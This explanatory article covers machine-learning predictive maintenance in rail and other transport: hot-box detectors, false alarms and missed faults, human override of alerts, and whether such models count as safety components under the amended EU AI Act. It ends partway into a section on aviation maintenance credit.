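# Machine-Learning Maintenance Systems in Transport: Safety Classification, Data Quality and Human Override

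## How maintenance models advise people, and where the advice can go wrong

Predictive maintenance means measuring a part's condition, using the measurements to estimate whether or when the part will fail, and scheduling work accordingly. It differs from scheduled maintenance, in which a workshop inspects or replaces a part after a fixed time or distance, whatever its condition. Railways, airlines, shipping companies and truck operators use predictive maintenance on bearings, gearboxes, compressors and engines. Most predictive maintenance systems are advisory. A person receives the output and decides what to do, and the system does not stop or control the vehicle.

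Machine-learning maintenance systems raise three questions. The first is whether the law classifies a model that only advises as a safety component, and whether a regulator lets the operator inspect less because of the model. The EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second question is whether the measurements and records of past faults are good enough to build a model and to notice when it has stopped being accurate. The third concerns human override, which is a person's decision to act against the system's recommendation, or to act when it has made none. All three are easiest to see on a single part, and a train's axle bearing is a good example because railways have monitored it for decades, mostly with simple rules and recently in part with learned models.

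### From the sensor to the workshop

An axle bearing, or journal bearing, sits at each end of an axle and carries the weight of the car while the axle turns. The review article *Advances in railway condition monitoring and fault diagnosis* (2026) lists wheelset and bearing failures among the leading causes of derailment. According to *Safety Advisory 2023-01* (2023), a notice from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, some bearings with large defects run at normal temperature for tens of thousands of miles. In others, the raceway, the groove in which the rollers run, breaks up quickly, the rollers go out of line, and friction can weaken the axle within minutes. The bearing is sealed, so a person walking along the train often sees nothing in either case.

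A maintenance model's advice starts with a measurement of heat, sound or vibration. The most common instrument is the hot-box detector, an infrared sensor beside the track that reads the temperature of each passing bearing. *An investigation into wayside hot-box detector efficacy and optimization* (Tarawneh, Aranda and colleagues, 2019) puts the number in the United States at over 6,000, typically 15 to 30 miles apart. The paper's field and laboratory tests suggest that the reading depends markedly on which spot of the bearing the sensor scans, so the data can be wrong before any software processes it. Trackside microphones pick up the noise of a damaged bearing, and wireless sensors on the train record its vibration. ScotRail uses wireless sensors on three classes of train, and it is extending the monitoring contract by 36 months, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's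 procurement site.

Software then turns the raw signal into a condition indicator, a number that tracks the part's health. For a hot-box detector, this may be how much hotter the bearing is than the surrounding air, or than the bearing at the other end of the same axle. In 2002, Union Pacific, a large US freight railroad, began computing how far each bearing's temperature departs from the spread across the whole train. Weather and a badly calibrated sensor affect all the bearings on a train alike, so they have little effect on the comparison. Vibration provides more information. In *Mitigating Train Derailments Through Proactive Condition Monitoring of Rolling Stock*, a lay summary of later work, Constantine Tarawneh, the lead researcher on the hot-box study, describes three steps: compare the overall vibration with the maximum for healthy bearings, identify the defective component from the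 vibration signature, and estimate the size of the defect from a known relation between size and vibration. The second step is possible because rollers strike a flaw on the inner ring at a different rate from a flaw on the outer ring.

A threshold connects the indicator to an action. At the time of its 2022 and 2023 derailments, Norfolk Southern, another large US railroad, required crews to stop and inspect a bearing that was between 170°F and 200°F hotter than the surrounding air, or at least 115°F hotter than its partner on the axle. If a bearing was more than 200°F hotter than the air, they had to take the car out of the train. *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* (Stephens, 2024) reports that US railroads have since lowered their common stop-and-inspect limit from 200°F to 170°F. *Hot axle box detectors hot wheel detectors* (Botella and Cabral, 2026),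 a survey by two consultants at the engineering firm Sener, reports that limits for similar rolling stock differ between countries by about 20°C. The same bearing could therefore stop a train in one country but not in another. A railway sets its limit partly by how many unnecessary stops it will accept.

A reading over the limit produces either an alert, which a person needs to investigate, or an alarm, which requires immediate action under the operator's rules. Botella and Cabral describe control centres that receive the message within five to ten seconds, ideally with a thermal image, camera stills, the wagon's number and the weather. A person there decides whether the train carries on, slows down, stops at the next siding or stops at once. Maintenance software can open a work order automatically. The company responsible for the vehicle's maintenance then diagnoses the fault, records what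 it did and closes the case, and an authorised person releases the vehicle to service.

Taking a flagged bearing apart in the workshop gives the best evidence of whether the alert was right. The people who run the model can use the finding to correct thresholds and retrain, but they cannot tell a good alert from a bad one if it stays in the workshop's files. Workshops have little reason to take apart bearings that no system has flagged, so a missed fault may leave no record until the bearing fails.

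### Rules and learned models

Some systems process the indicator with a learned model before applying a threshold, while others compare the indicator with the threshold directly. A fixed-threshold rule needs no training data, and anyone can check its result by hand, but a bearing can be in poor condition and still read below the limit. Trend rules partly fix this by following each bearing from detector to detector. Canadian National began doing this in 1997, and the US industry adopted a common trend rule in November 2023, after the data company Railinc compared 150 algorithms in use at the large railroads.

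A learned anomaly detector learns from records of ordinary running, perhaps thousands of train passages, and scores how unusual a new reading is. It needs few or no examples of failure, so it is well suited to parts that seldom fail. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean a fault, since a different type of brake or a spell of hard frost will also raise it. Botella and Cabral describe such scores as a reason to look at a bearing during its next scheduled maintenance, which is a much milder response than stopping a train.

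A failure classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and outputs a named fault, usually with a confidence figure. It can name only the kinds of fault in its training data. Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), for example, uses image-recognition models to find track defects. Its two diagnostic trains film and measure about 2,000 km of track a month at up to 120 km/h, and the models pick out as many as 1,500 defects, most of them minor, according to Le News' *How Swiss Rail uses AI to find track defects* (2026). SBB's first attempts about a decade ago produced too many errors. The present models are better, but they still cover only particular defects in particular places. They don't detect damage to an overhead-line mast, for instance, so a person has to spot it.

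Remaining-life models estimate how long a part will last, in days, hours or kilometres. They need records of parts that were used until they failed, and a well-run railway has few of those because it removes bearings before they fail. The danger of an overestimate depends on when the next workshop visit comes. If a model predicts that a bearing will last another 60,000 km but it has only 20,000 km left, the error is harmless if the visit comes within 20,000 km and dangerous if it comes at 40,000 km.

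The results operators have released make it hard to tell how much machine learning improves on rules. Botella and Cabral cite a trial at Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, that produced about 30% fewer false alarms than rules alone, and a similar figure from the high-speed line between Madrid and Barcelona. Both figures cover only false alarms, which a model can reduce by flagging less, so without a matching count of missed faults they are weak evidence of improvement. The two consultants want railways to keep producing the rule-based result alongside the model's so that staff can compare them.

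### Missed faults, false alarms and rare defects

A maintenance model can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm about a sound part. Recall is the share of real faults that the model flags. When faults are rare, most warnings can be false alarms even if recall is high.

Suppose that 1 bearing in 10,000 is faulty, that the system has 95% recall, and that it flags 1% of sound bearings by mistake. For a million bearings the counts are these:

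| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 flagged bearings, 95 are faulty, so only 0.94% of alerts are real. If *p* is the share of faulty parts, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate among sound parts, the share of alerts that are real is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Perfect recall would raise this share only to 0.99%, whereas lowering *f* could raise it much further.

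Botella and Cabral list two targets that railways commonly write into service contracts. Detectors should catch at least 95% of overheating bearings, and nuisance alarms should make up no more than 5% of all alarms. The 5% is easy to confuse with the 1% in the example, which is a share of sound bearings, not of alarms. With 95 true alarms, the second target allows at most 5 false alarms among 999,900 sound bearings, a rate about 2,000 times lower than 1%.

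One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second detector to confirm the reading. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01% and recall to about 90%, and nearly half of the confirmed alerts would be real. However, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a dragging brake that raises the first reading will probably raise the second as well. The train also has to reach the second detector before anyone acts.

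Raising the threshold is the simpler way to cut false alarms, but it means missing more faults. In an older blind test published by the Federal Railroad Administration, a hand-built expert system using trackside microphones identified about 40% of the bearings bad enough to condemn on an average pass, with 5% false selections. Lower thresholds caught more of the bad bearings but also flagged far more sound ones.

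Field records show that hot-box detectors both flag sound bearings and miss defective ones. Tarawneh and colleagues report that between 2001 and 2007 the bearing maker Amsted Rail found no defect in nearly 40% of the bearings that railroads had removed after a detector flagged them. They also cite 151 defective bearings that detectors missed in the United States and Canada between 2009 and 2018, each of which led to a derailment. These figures are old and concern detectors with fixed thresholds. The 40% also covers only bearings that were removed after people had screened the alerts, so it cannot be used as the false-alarm rate of a detector or a model.

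Recall also doesn't measure how early a warning comes. In one case that Tarawneh and colleagues mention, a bearing failed 96 seconds after it passed a detector without setting off an alarm. An alarm would have counted as a success in the recall figure, but the crew would have had only about a minute and a half to respond. For a maintenance model, the useful figure is recall at a stated lead time that is long enough for someone to act.

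### Three decisions called override

People use "override" for three very different decisions: keeping a flagged part in service, inspecting an unflagged part, and refusing a recommendation to postpone work.

Two Norfolk Southern derailments in 2022, both described by the Federal Railroad Administration, show how a flagged bearing can stay in service. The detectors used fixed thresholds, but the decisions that followed would have been much the same with a learned model. In July, detectors logged a series of warnings about one bearing on a train bound for Macon, Georgia. The crew stopped and found grease sprayed onto the next car, a sign of a leaking bearing. The crew was told to continue and watch the axle. The train ran about 75 miles past further detectors with no new alert, and staff at Macon moved the car to another train without a mechanical inspection. An email to dispatchers called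 the bearing condemnable but said the repair could wait until the next switching stop if someone judged the bearing safe to move. The car derailed at Warner Robins two days after the first train had set out.

In October, near Sandusky, Ohio, a crew stopped after a dispatcher's warning and saw smoke coming from a bearing. They asked several times to leave the vehicle behind. After two hours the railroad sent an electrician, who reported that the smoke had stopped and the bearing had cooled. Both were to be expected, because the bearing had not turned for two hours. People higher up in the railroad overrode the warning against the crew's wishes, and the train got only another seven miles.

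It can be reasonable to keep a flagged part in service. If about two in five removed bearings are sound, a fair number of decisions to keep one running must turn out harmless, and those don't appear in accident reports. But in the second supplement to *Safety Advisory 2023-01* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration counted five more accidents with suspected bearing failures and judged that better decision-making or analysis of the detector data might have prevented at least three. It also asked railroads to staff their monitoring desks during all hours of operation, with cover for breaks.

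In those cases, someone had a recorded warning to respond to, but the model gives no reason to inspect a part it has not flagged. Tarawneh describes a test bearing whose vibration exceeded the limit for healthy bearings after 730 hours, while its temperature stayed normal throughout. Teardown showed that the inner ring was cracked and badly damaged. A railway that measured only temperature would have had no abnormal reading to investigate. In the worked example, the five missed faults are among 989,906 unflagged bearings, about 1 in 198,000, which is too many for a reviewer to search. To find such a fault, a person needs other evidence, such as a noise, a smell, a reading from a second type of sensor or the results of an inspection that falls due whether or not the model has flagged anything.

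A system can also recommend delaying work, for example by leaving a wheelset for another 50,000 km or inspecting every second year instead of every year. An engineer who refuses must justify a definite cost to avoid a risk that will probably not materialise, and the refusal looks wasteful if the workshop then finds a sound bearing. An engineer who accepts the delay usually hears nothing more about it. Wrongly accepting a delay does harm when the system has also missed a fault, because it removes the visit at which someone might have found the defect.

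### Advice on paper, dependence in practice

Botella and Cabral write that hot-box detectors "operate in advisory mode" and conclude that their role in rail safety is "not auxiliary but central". The detectors are advisory because none of them applies the brakes, and a person always decides what to do. They can still be central, because if walking inspections seldom reveal a bad bearing, there is little else to prevent it from causing a derailment.

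An organisation can come to depend on a monitor without anyone deciding to. At first the monitor supplements a periodic inspection. It finds most defects earlier, so the inspectors find fewer and the inspection starts to seem a waste of money. The operator lengthens the interval between inspections and later drops them, and the people who knew how to do them move to other work. The manual still describes the system as advisory, but nobody now looks at a part and decides what to do about it unless the monitor raises an alert.

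Dropping a periodic inspection can greatly reduce safety even though the model has not changed. In the example, the model misses 5 of the 100 faulty bearings. Suppose the inspection would have caught 4 of those 5 in time (an invented figure). Without it, the number of faulty bearings not caught in time rises from 1 to 5. Testing the model on its own would not reveal this difference, because its recall is 95% in both cases.

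Suppliers sell these systems partly on the claim that they make some inspections unnecessary. Hitachi Rail is fitting sensors to the wheelsets and bogies (the wheeled frames under the cars) of Great Western Railway's 93 high-speed trains in Britain. The Engineer's *Wireless sensors to keep high speed rail fleet on the tracks* reports the company's claim that the monitoring can replace periodic inspections, cut downtime for bogie overhaul by up to half, and give the fleet over 100 extra days of availability a year. Much of that gain would come from dropping the inspections. voestalpine's *Intelligent Condition Monitoring* (2026) presents trackside microphones as an alternative to rigid maintenance intervals, and Indian Link's *Wabtec wins Predictive Maintenance Contract from Indian Railways* reports a similar claim for 97 sets of bearing and wheel monitors. These claims describe what the products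 allow and do not show that any operator has dropped an inspection. An operator needs formal approval, called maintenance credit in aviation, to drop an inspection that a rule requires.

When no rule requires a monitoring system, operators can come to depend on it without the regulator knowing. Botella and Cabral write that US federal rules prescribe what a railroad must do about a hot bearing alarm. But the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, stated in 2023 that no federal regulation required hot-box detectors for freight trains or governed their inspection, calibration and maintenance.

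An operator's response to a monitor outage is a fair indication of how much it depends on the monitor. A detector site that just meets the usual target of 98% availability is down for about seven days a year. If trains run slower during an outage, or someone checks the bearings by other means, the operator has treated the detector as a safeguard and kept a substitute for it. If trains run as usual, their bearings go unmeasured until the next detector or inspection.

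## The EU AI Act: when a maintenance model is a safety component

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Most of its detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, and a maintenance model usually becomes high-risk by being a safety component of something larger, such as a train. The model's classification depends on its purpose and on what could happen if it is wrong, so an operator's dependence on it can affect the classification even if the manual calls it advisory.

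The duties fall mainly on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system and sells it, or puts it into service, under its own name. The deployer uses the system. In transport, the deployer is normally the operator or its maintenance company.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component in Article 3(14) and added paragraphs (1a), (1b) and (1c) to Article 6, which governs classification. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

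### The test step by step

Under Article 6(1), a maintenance model built into or added to a vehicle is high-risk if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. Is it a component of a product that falls under one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act?
3. Is it a safety component?
4. Does the product need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before the product goes on the market or into service?

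Software that is itself a regulated product skips the second and third questions, but this is unusual for maintenance models.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A learned bearing model clearly does this. A hot-box detector with a fixed temperature limit probably doesn't, because people chose the limit and the software only compares a reading with it. Hand-built expert systems are harder to classify. The European Parliament and Council put expert and knowledge-based systems on a new list of AI types for assessment bodies, so a rule-based system that diagnoses bearing noise could fall under the Act even if it learned nothing from data.

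Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it passes either of two tests, which can be called the purpose test and the failure test. It passes the purpose test if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. It passes the failure test if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property, whatever its purpose.

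The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b), also new, overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. A provider whose product's purpose is among the exclusions therefore still has to work out what a wrong output could lead to.

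Most vehicles clearly meet the condition on outside assessment, since new types of train, aircraft and car need outside approval anyway. The condition is harder to apply where a manufacturer may certify its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that count as proof of compliance. In its draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, the European Commission treats such products as meeting the condition. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this broad reading captures more AI systems than businesses may have assumed. Manufacturers keep their choice of procedure under the amended Act, so a product containing a high-risk system can still go to market without an outside body examining it.

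Under Article 6(1c), an outside assessment no longer counts towards high-risk classification if it is needed solely for reasons such as radio interference. A wireless vibration sensor is radio equipment, which sometimes needs an outside assessment because it could interfere with other users of the spectrum. Without this paragraph, a bearing model built into the sensor might have become high-risk because of the sensor's transmitter.

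### Old and new wording

| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | No definition | An intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of persons or property |
| Efficiency, convenience and similar uses | No express exclusion | Excluded if the system serves only non-safety aspects |
| Failure test | Failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property | Same words in Article 3(14); Article 6(1b) repeats the rule but leaves out property |
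| Outside assessment for radio-spectrum reasons alone | No express rule | Does not count |

The failure test in Article 3(14) has not changed, so most models that qualified under it before still do. An exception might be a model that forecasts wear in the refrigeration units of freight wagons, sold purely to save on repairs, where a missed fault would spoil the cargo without hurting anyone. Article 3(14) covers damage to property, but Article 6(1a) appears to exclude this model, and Article 6(1b) brings back only systems that would endanger health and safety, so the model is probably not a safety component. Such cases will be rare in transport, because a fault that could wreck a vehicle usually endangers people too.

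A more important mismatch concerns use and intention. Article 6(1a) refers to what systems "are solely used for", whereas recital 7, in the explanatory text at the front of the amending regulation, refers to what they are intended for. The Article's wording makes the operator's practice relevant. A workshop that relies on a cost-saving model to decide which bearings don't need inspection is not using it solely for non-safety purposes, even if the supplier intended only those purposes.

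### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes maintenance in its examples of safety functions, although neither version of the definition mentions it. One example is detecting a need for maintenance or inspection where neglecting the work may lead to physical harm. The draft also describes an AI system that detects whether parts are worn, if the parts are safety-related or their failure may harm people or property. An axle-bearing model closely fits that description.

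A model that only flags a bearing for a planner's attention can have a safety function, because the example does not require the system to stop the vehicle or order the repair. The draft lists automatic protective action, such as a safe stop, as a separate example. The Commission's position on recruitment software is similar. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), such a system can still be high-risk when a human formally makes the final decision.

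The European Commission also interprets malfunctioning broadly to include false negatives, false positives, loss of availability and drift (a change after deployment that makes a model less accurate). A maintenance model can therefore malfunction even when its software runs as designed. In the earlier example of a model with 95% recall, each of the five missed bearings would count as a malfunction. To answer the failure test, a provider has to show that a missed fault would not put anyone in danger, for instance because something else would catch it. Good average accuracy is not enough. The Commission does, however, require the danger to be more than theoretical in the context of the product.

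The European Commission states in the draft's general chapter that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The draft also quotes Article 3(14) as it stood before the amendment, although it already uses the postponed application dates. This probably matters little for the maintenance example, because the Commission's explanation of a safety function is almost word for word the one lawmakers adopted in July. The final version will still need to address the new paragraphs of Article 6.

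No final version of the guidelines seems to have appeared yet. The European Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow. The article on recruitment software, dated 12 November 2026, still refers to draft guidance. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

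### Four models classified

The four examples below assume that the model is part of a passenger train and that the train needed an outside assessment. The results come from applying the amended Act and the draft guidelines, and no court or authority has ruled on any of the examples.

| Model | Purpose test | Failure test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing wear, sold to prevent derailments | Met | Usually met | Safety component |
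| Bearing wear, sold to cut costs; operator then drops inspections | Not met on the supplier's description | Met once inspections stop | Safety component after the change |
| Train doors, sold to reduce delays | Not met | Not met for most door faults | Not a safety component, with exceptions |
| Air conditioning | Not met | Not met in ordinary use | Not a safety component |

The bearing model sold to prevent derailments is the simplest case. Its provider offers it as a way to reduce a stated risk to people, so the purpose test is enough to classify it as a safety component.

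The same model has no safety function if its supplier offers it only as a way to cut costs by planning workshop visits and ordering spare parts. Whether it is a safety component then depends on the failure test, which depends on what else protects the train. The European Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard. While the operator keeps its periodic inspections, a bearing that the model misses is about as likely to be found as before the operator bought the model, so it is hard to say that the model has increased the hazard.

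As in the earlier worked example, nothing else may detect the faulty bearing once the operator drops the inspections. The train then stays in an unsafe state because people relied on the absence of an alert, and the Commission gives remaining in an unsafe state as an example of endangerment. A supplier would have a weak argument that the operator's decision raised the hazard and the software did not, because the Commission's reading of the failure test includes how much influence the system has over the hazard, and the operator's decision greatly increased that influence.

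Whether the door model is a safety component depends partly on which faults it covers. If it misses a worn motor, the door sticks and the train leaves late, and the Commission does not regard minor service degradation as endangerment. A defective lock or trapped-hand sensor could injure someone. But trains commonly have a separate circuit that prevents departure until the doors are shut, so a missed lock fault would seldom cause harm by itself. The classification would change if the operator used the model to replace periodic tests of the locks and sensors. The draft treats an AI system that controls the closing of lift doors as a possible safety component, but that system can injure someone directly, whereas a maintenance model only predicts that a part will wear out.

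An air-conditioning maintenance model is not normally a safety component, because a missed fault usually just leaves passengers too hot or too cold. The Commission takes the same view of a thermostat whose failure causes only discomfort or higher bills. It treats software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or explosion. An air-conditioning model would be closer to the gas appliance example if it were the only check for electrical overheating in the unit, or if staff relied on it to keep a sealed train habitable in extreme heat.

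### Avoiding classification by choice of words

A provider has considerable but not complete control over the purpose test. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, but the European Commission points out that this specification includes promotional and sales materials and statements as well as the instructions and technical documentation. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a use if the overall presentation promotes it.

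This matters for suppliers that advertise fewer inspections. Hitachi Rail makes that claim about trains in Britain, where the Act does not apply. A supplier making the same claim in the EU would struggle to argue that its product only saves money, because railways inspect wheelsets largely to prevent accidents, and a product offered as a replacement for inspections takes over that purpose.

How a provider describes a system has little effect on whether it meets the failure test. The European Commission's table comparing the two tests lists instructions, documentation and promotional material as the main evidence of a safety function. For the failure test, the evidence is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail and with what effects. A provider might still argue that intention matters under both tests, because Article 6(1) covers only a system "intended to be used as a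 safety component". The Commission rejects this reading in its draft, and Article 6(1b) makes it harder to defend, because under that paragraph systems with dangerous failures "shall qualify" as safety components. Only the Court of Justice could reject the argument definitively.

A provider can still honestly describe a product as cost-saving, and the operator can then create the risk by using it for a different purpose. Under Article 25(1), a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. An operator that starts using a planning tool in place of safety inspections has arguably done this. Article 25(2), as amended, then requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt from this requirement if it clearly specified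 that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The operator could then be responsible for a model without any right under Article 25(2) to see its training data and weaknesses. The operator can protect itself by securing that access in the purchase contract, before it has any plan to cut inspections.

The way the Act is enforced also limits its effect. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. If a provider wrongly classifies its model as not high-risk, the mistake may go unnoticed until an authority examines the product or an accident happens.

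### Software that stays on the ground

An operator may build a maintenance model for its own fleet and run it in an office rather than on the trains, using readings from sensors on board or beside the track. The Act also covers systems that an organisation develops and puts into service for its own use, so the operator is both provider and deployer. It is less clear whether the model is a component of a product, and without a product Article 6(1) does not apply.

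The European Commission's draft guidelines can be read either way on whether an operator's own maintenance program is a safety component of a train. Under them, Article 6(1) applies whether or not the AI system is embedded in the product, and the Commission mentions software updates, add-ons and remote services. But the Commission also describes a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of a regulated product. A remote service can meet that description if the manufacturer designed the train to work with it. It is less clear how an operator's own program becomes part of a train that was already approved and in service when the program was written.

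The case for calling such a model a component is strongest when the manufacturer supplies sensors, data link and remote analysis as a package with the train, and the train's maintenance instructions depend on the analysis. A kit that another company adds later, with its own sensors on the axle boxes, is an add-on in the ordinary sense and probably counts too. The case is weakest for a model that uses data from trackside detectors, because it isn't connected to any particular train and scores every passing wagon, regardless of who built or owns the wagon. Calling the model part of the detector strengthens the case only if the detector is itself a product covered by a law listed in Annex I.

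If that is right, where the software runs can matter more than how much people depend on it. A vibration model in a manufacturer's package could be a safety component, while a trackside model that a whole freight network relies on to find overheating bearings might not be. Article 6(1b) may not remove this difference, because it makes systems with dangerous failures safety components, but Article 6(1) still requires a safety component of a product. None of the rail or road-vehicle examples in the draft concerns ground-based maintenance software. The Commission has left room for more detailed guidance by sector, and rail operators would benefit from guidance on this question.

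### What follows from classification

The consequences of classification differ between products because Annex I has two parts. Section A includes cableways, lifts and recreational craft. Section B includes rail, civil aviation, motor vehicles and marine equipment. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes this as a shared method of classification with different consequences for each product regime.

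If a supplier adapts its bearing model to the drive wheel of a cable car, and the model is a safety component of the installation, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. These include rules on training data (Article 10), human oversight (Article 14), accuracy (Article 15) and monitoring after sale (Article 72). The Commission may limit particular requirements where the cableway law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

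The same model on a train is also high-risk, but almost none of this applies to it directly. Under Article 2(2), as amended, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. Article 60a lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions under an agreed plan. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws, and Articles 110 to 112 cover consumer lawsuits, systems already in use and later reviews of the Act. The article on fines does not apply, so a supplier would not face a fine under the Act for training its bearing model on poor data.

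The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are supposed to take effect through sector law. In aviation, the Commission must take them into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components. The amendment extends this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. "Take into account" lets the Commission adapt the requirements to the sector. There is no deadline, and Recital 27 states only that the sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". In the meantime, existing approval rules for aircraft and risk-assessment rules for railways apply whether or not a model is high-risk.

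The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The aviation clauses mention only the technical requirements. A provider would notice drift through monitoring after sale, so the provider of a learned model for port cranes may have a clearer duty to monitor it than the provider of one for aircraft engines.

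The short list in Article 2(2) also produces odd results. Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, is not on the list. On a literal reading, an operator has this duty for its air-conditioning model, which is not high-risk, but not for its high-risk bearing model. The list includes Article 6(1) but not the new paragraphs (1a) to (1c). These probably still apply to trains, because Article 6(1a) states that it applies for the purposes of the whole regulation, including Article 6(1). The list also omits the definition in Article 3(14), even though Article 6(1) would make no sense without it.

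### Road traffic and the application dates

A maintenance model can also be high-risk without being part of a regulated product. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These systems fall under Article 6(2), which does not make high-risk status depend on outside assessment. The European Commission's summary page *AI Act* gives "transport" as an example of critical infrastructure, but road traffic is the only kind of transport that point 2 names, so a model that monitors railway track is not high-risk under that point.

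A model that forecasts failures of the ventilation fans in a road tunnel could be a safety component under the Act. The fans clear smoke in a fire, and if the model misses a worn motor, they may fail when people need to escape. Recital 55 describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it or the people who use it, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A supplier might argue that its model protects nobody directly, because it only causes someone to open a work order. The water-pressure example weakens that argument, since monitoring pressure does not repair a pipe either.

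The Annex III route does not depend on a product, so it can also cover software that runs on the ground. A road authority's in-house model can be high-risk even if it runs in an office, and the Act's full requirements then apply directly. Under Article 6(3), the provider may still show that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system. Osborne Clarke cautions that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

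The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those for road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Article 6(1) and Annex I. These dates are fixed and, as Legal 500 notes, do not depend on whether the harmonised standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another extension. For trains and aircraft, classification takes effect on the 2028 date, but there may be no AI-specific requirements in place by then.

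Systems already in service before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that this applies by type and model, so once a supplier has lawfully put one unit into service before that date, it can keep selling identical units without new obligations. The recital does not mention retraining. Retraining a bearing model every year on new workshop findings changes the model's outputs, perhaps substantially, while the software around it stays the same. How long many older models remain outside the rules will depend on whether this counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

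### The case for and against the narrower definition

According to recital 7, the lawmakers changed the definition because providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems were safety components, which risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified. This concern is reasonable for maintenance software, because almost any part of a train has some connection with safety. Without a definition of safety function, a cautious lawyer might have put the air-conditioning model in the same class as the bearing model. The company would then have paid for documentation and assessment with money it could have spent on better sensors. Heavy duties on learned models could also make a fixed threshold more attractive simply because it is not an AI system, even where the learned model would find more faults.

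Providers have also had few standards to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. A clear definition at least means that companies with harmless products don't have to wait for the remaining standards.

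The first argument against classifying a maintenance model as a safety component is that lawmakers excluded service efficiency, performance optimisation and automation from the qualifying purposes. Suppliers normally describe predictive maintenance in these terms, even for parts whose failure can kill people. If the purpose test stood alone, the same bearing model could be inside or outside the high-risk class depending on which railway department the supplier was selling to. The European Commission says the failure test is there to ensure that safety relevance does not depend only on the intended purpose.

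The amendment kept the failure test, and Article 6(1b) reinforces it for people's health and safety, so the definition is less narrow than it appears from the list of exclusions. Timing remains a problem because a provider classifies its model before selling it, when the operator still inspects its bearings and a missed fault looks harmless, but the operator may stop those inspections years later. Neither the new definition nor the new paragraphs of Article 6 require the operator to tell the provider when the inspections end, or require the provider to ask.

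## Aircraft, ships and road vehicles: when monitoring may replace an inspection

Under the AI Act, an operator can stop inspecting a part without telling the company that supplied the monitoring model. In aviation, the operator needs permission first if the aircraft's approved maintenance programme requires the inspection. This permission, called maintenance credit, allows the operator to replace or drop a required inspection or part replacement, or do it less often, because a monitoring system covers the same failure.

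Maintenance credit is a second way that advice becomes safety-relevant, depending on what the monitoring replaces. Sensors and software can run on a gearbox for years without anyone proving that they find faults, as long as every inspection continues as before. But if the manufacturer wants to use the readings to lengthen the gearbox's overhaul interval, it must prove that the system finds faults, even if the output is still only displayed to a technician.

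### Three uses of one vibration monitor

Helicopters have the most detailed scheme, partly because a helicopter has no spare rotor or main gearbox. Sensors record vibration in flight, and software, usually on a ground computer, calculates condition indicators from it. For large helicopters, *CS 29.1465 Vibration Health Monitoring* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires a system that a manufacturer submits for certification to provide "a reliable means of early detection" of the failures it monitors. Further conditions apply where operating rules require such a system, as they do for some offshore flights.

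The guidance on how to comply is in EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), which separates three uses of a monitor:

| Use | What else protects the part | Evidence of fault detection before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary information | Other measures are sufficient | None under CS 29.1465 |
| Required by an operating rule | Other measures are sufficient | Indirect evidence is enough |
| Maintenance credit | Safety depends at least partly on the monitor | Direct evidence from tests or service |

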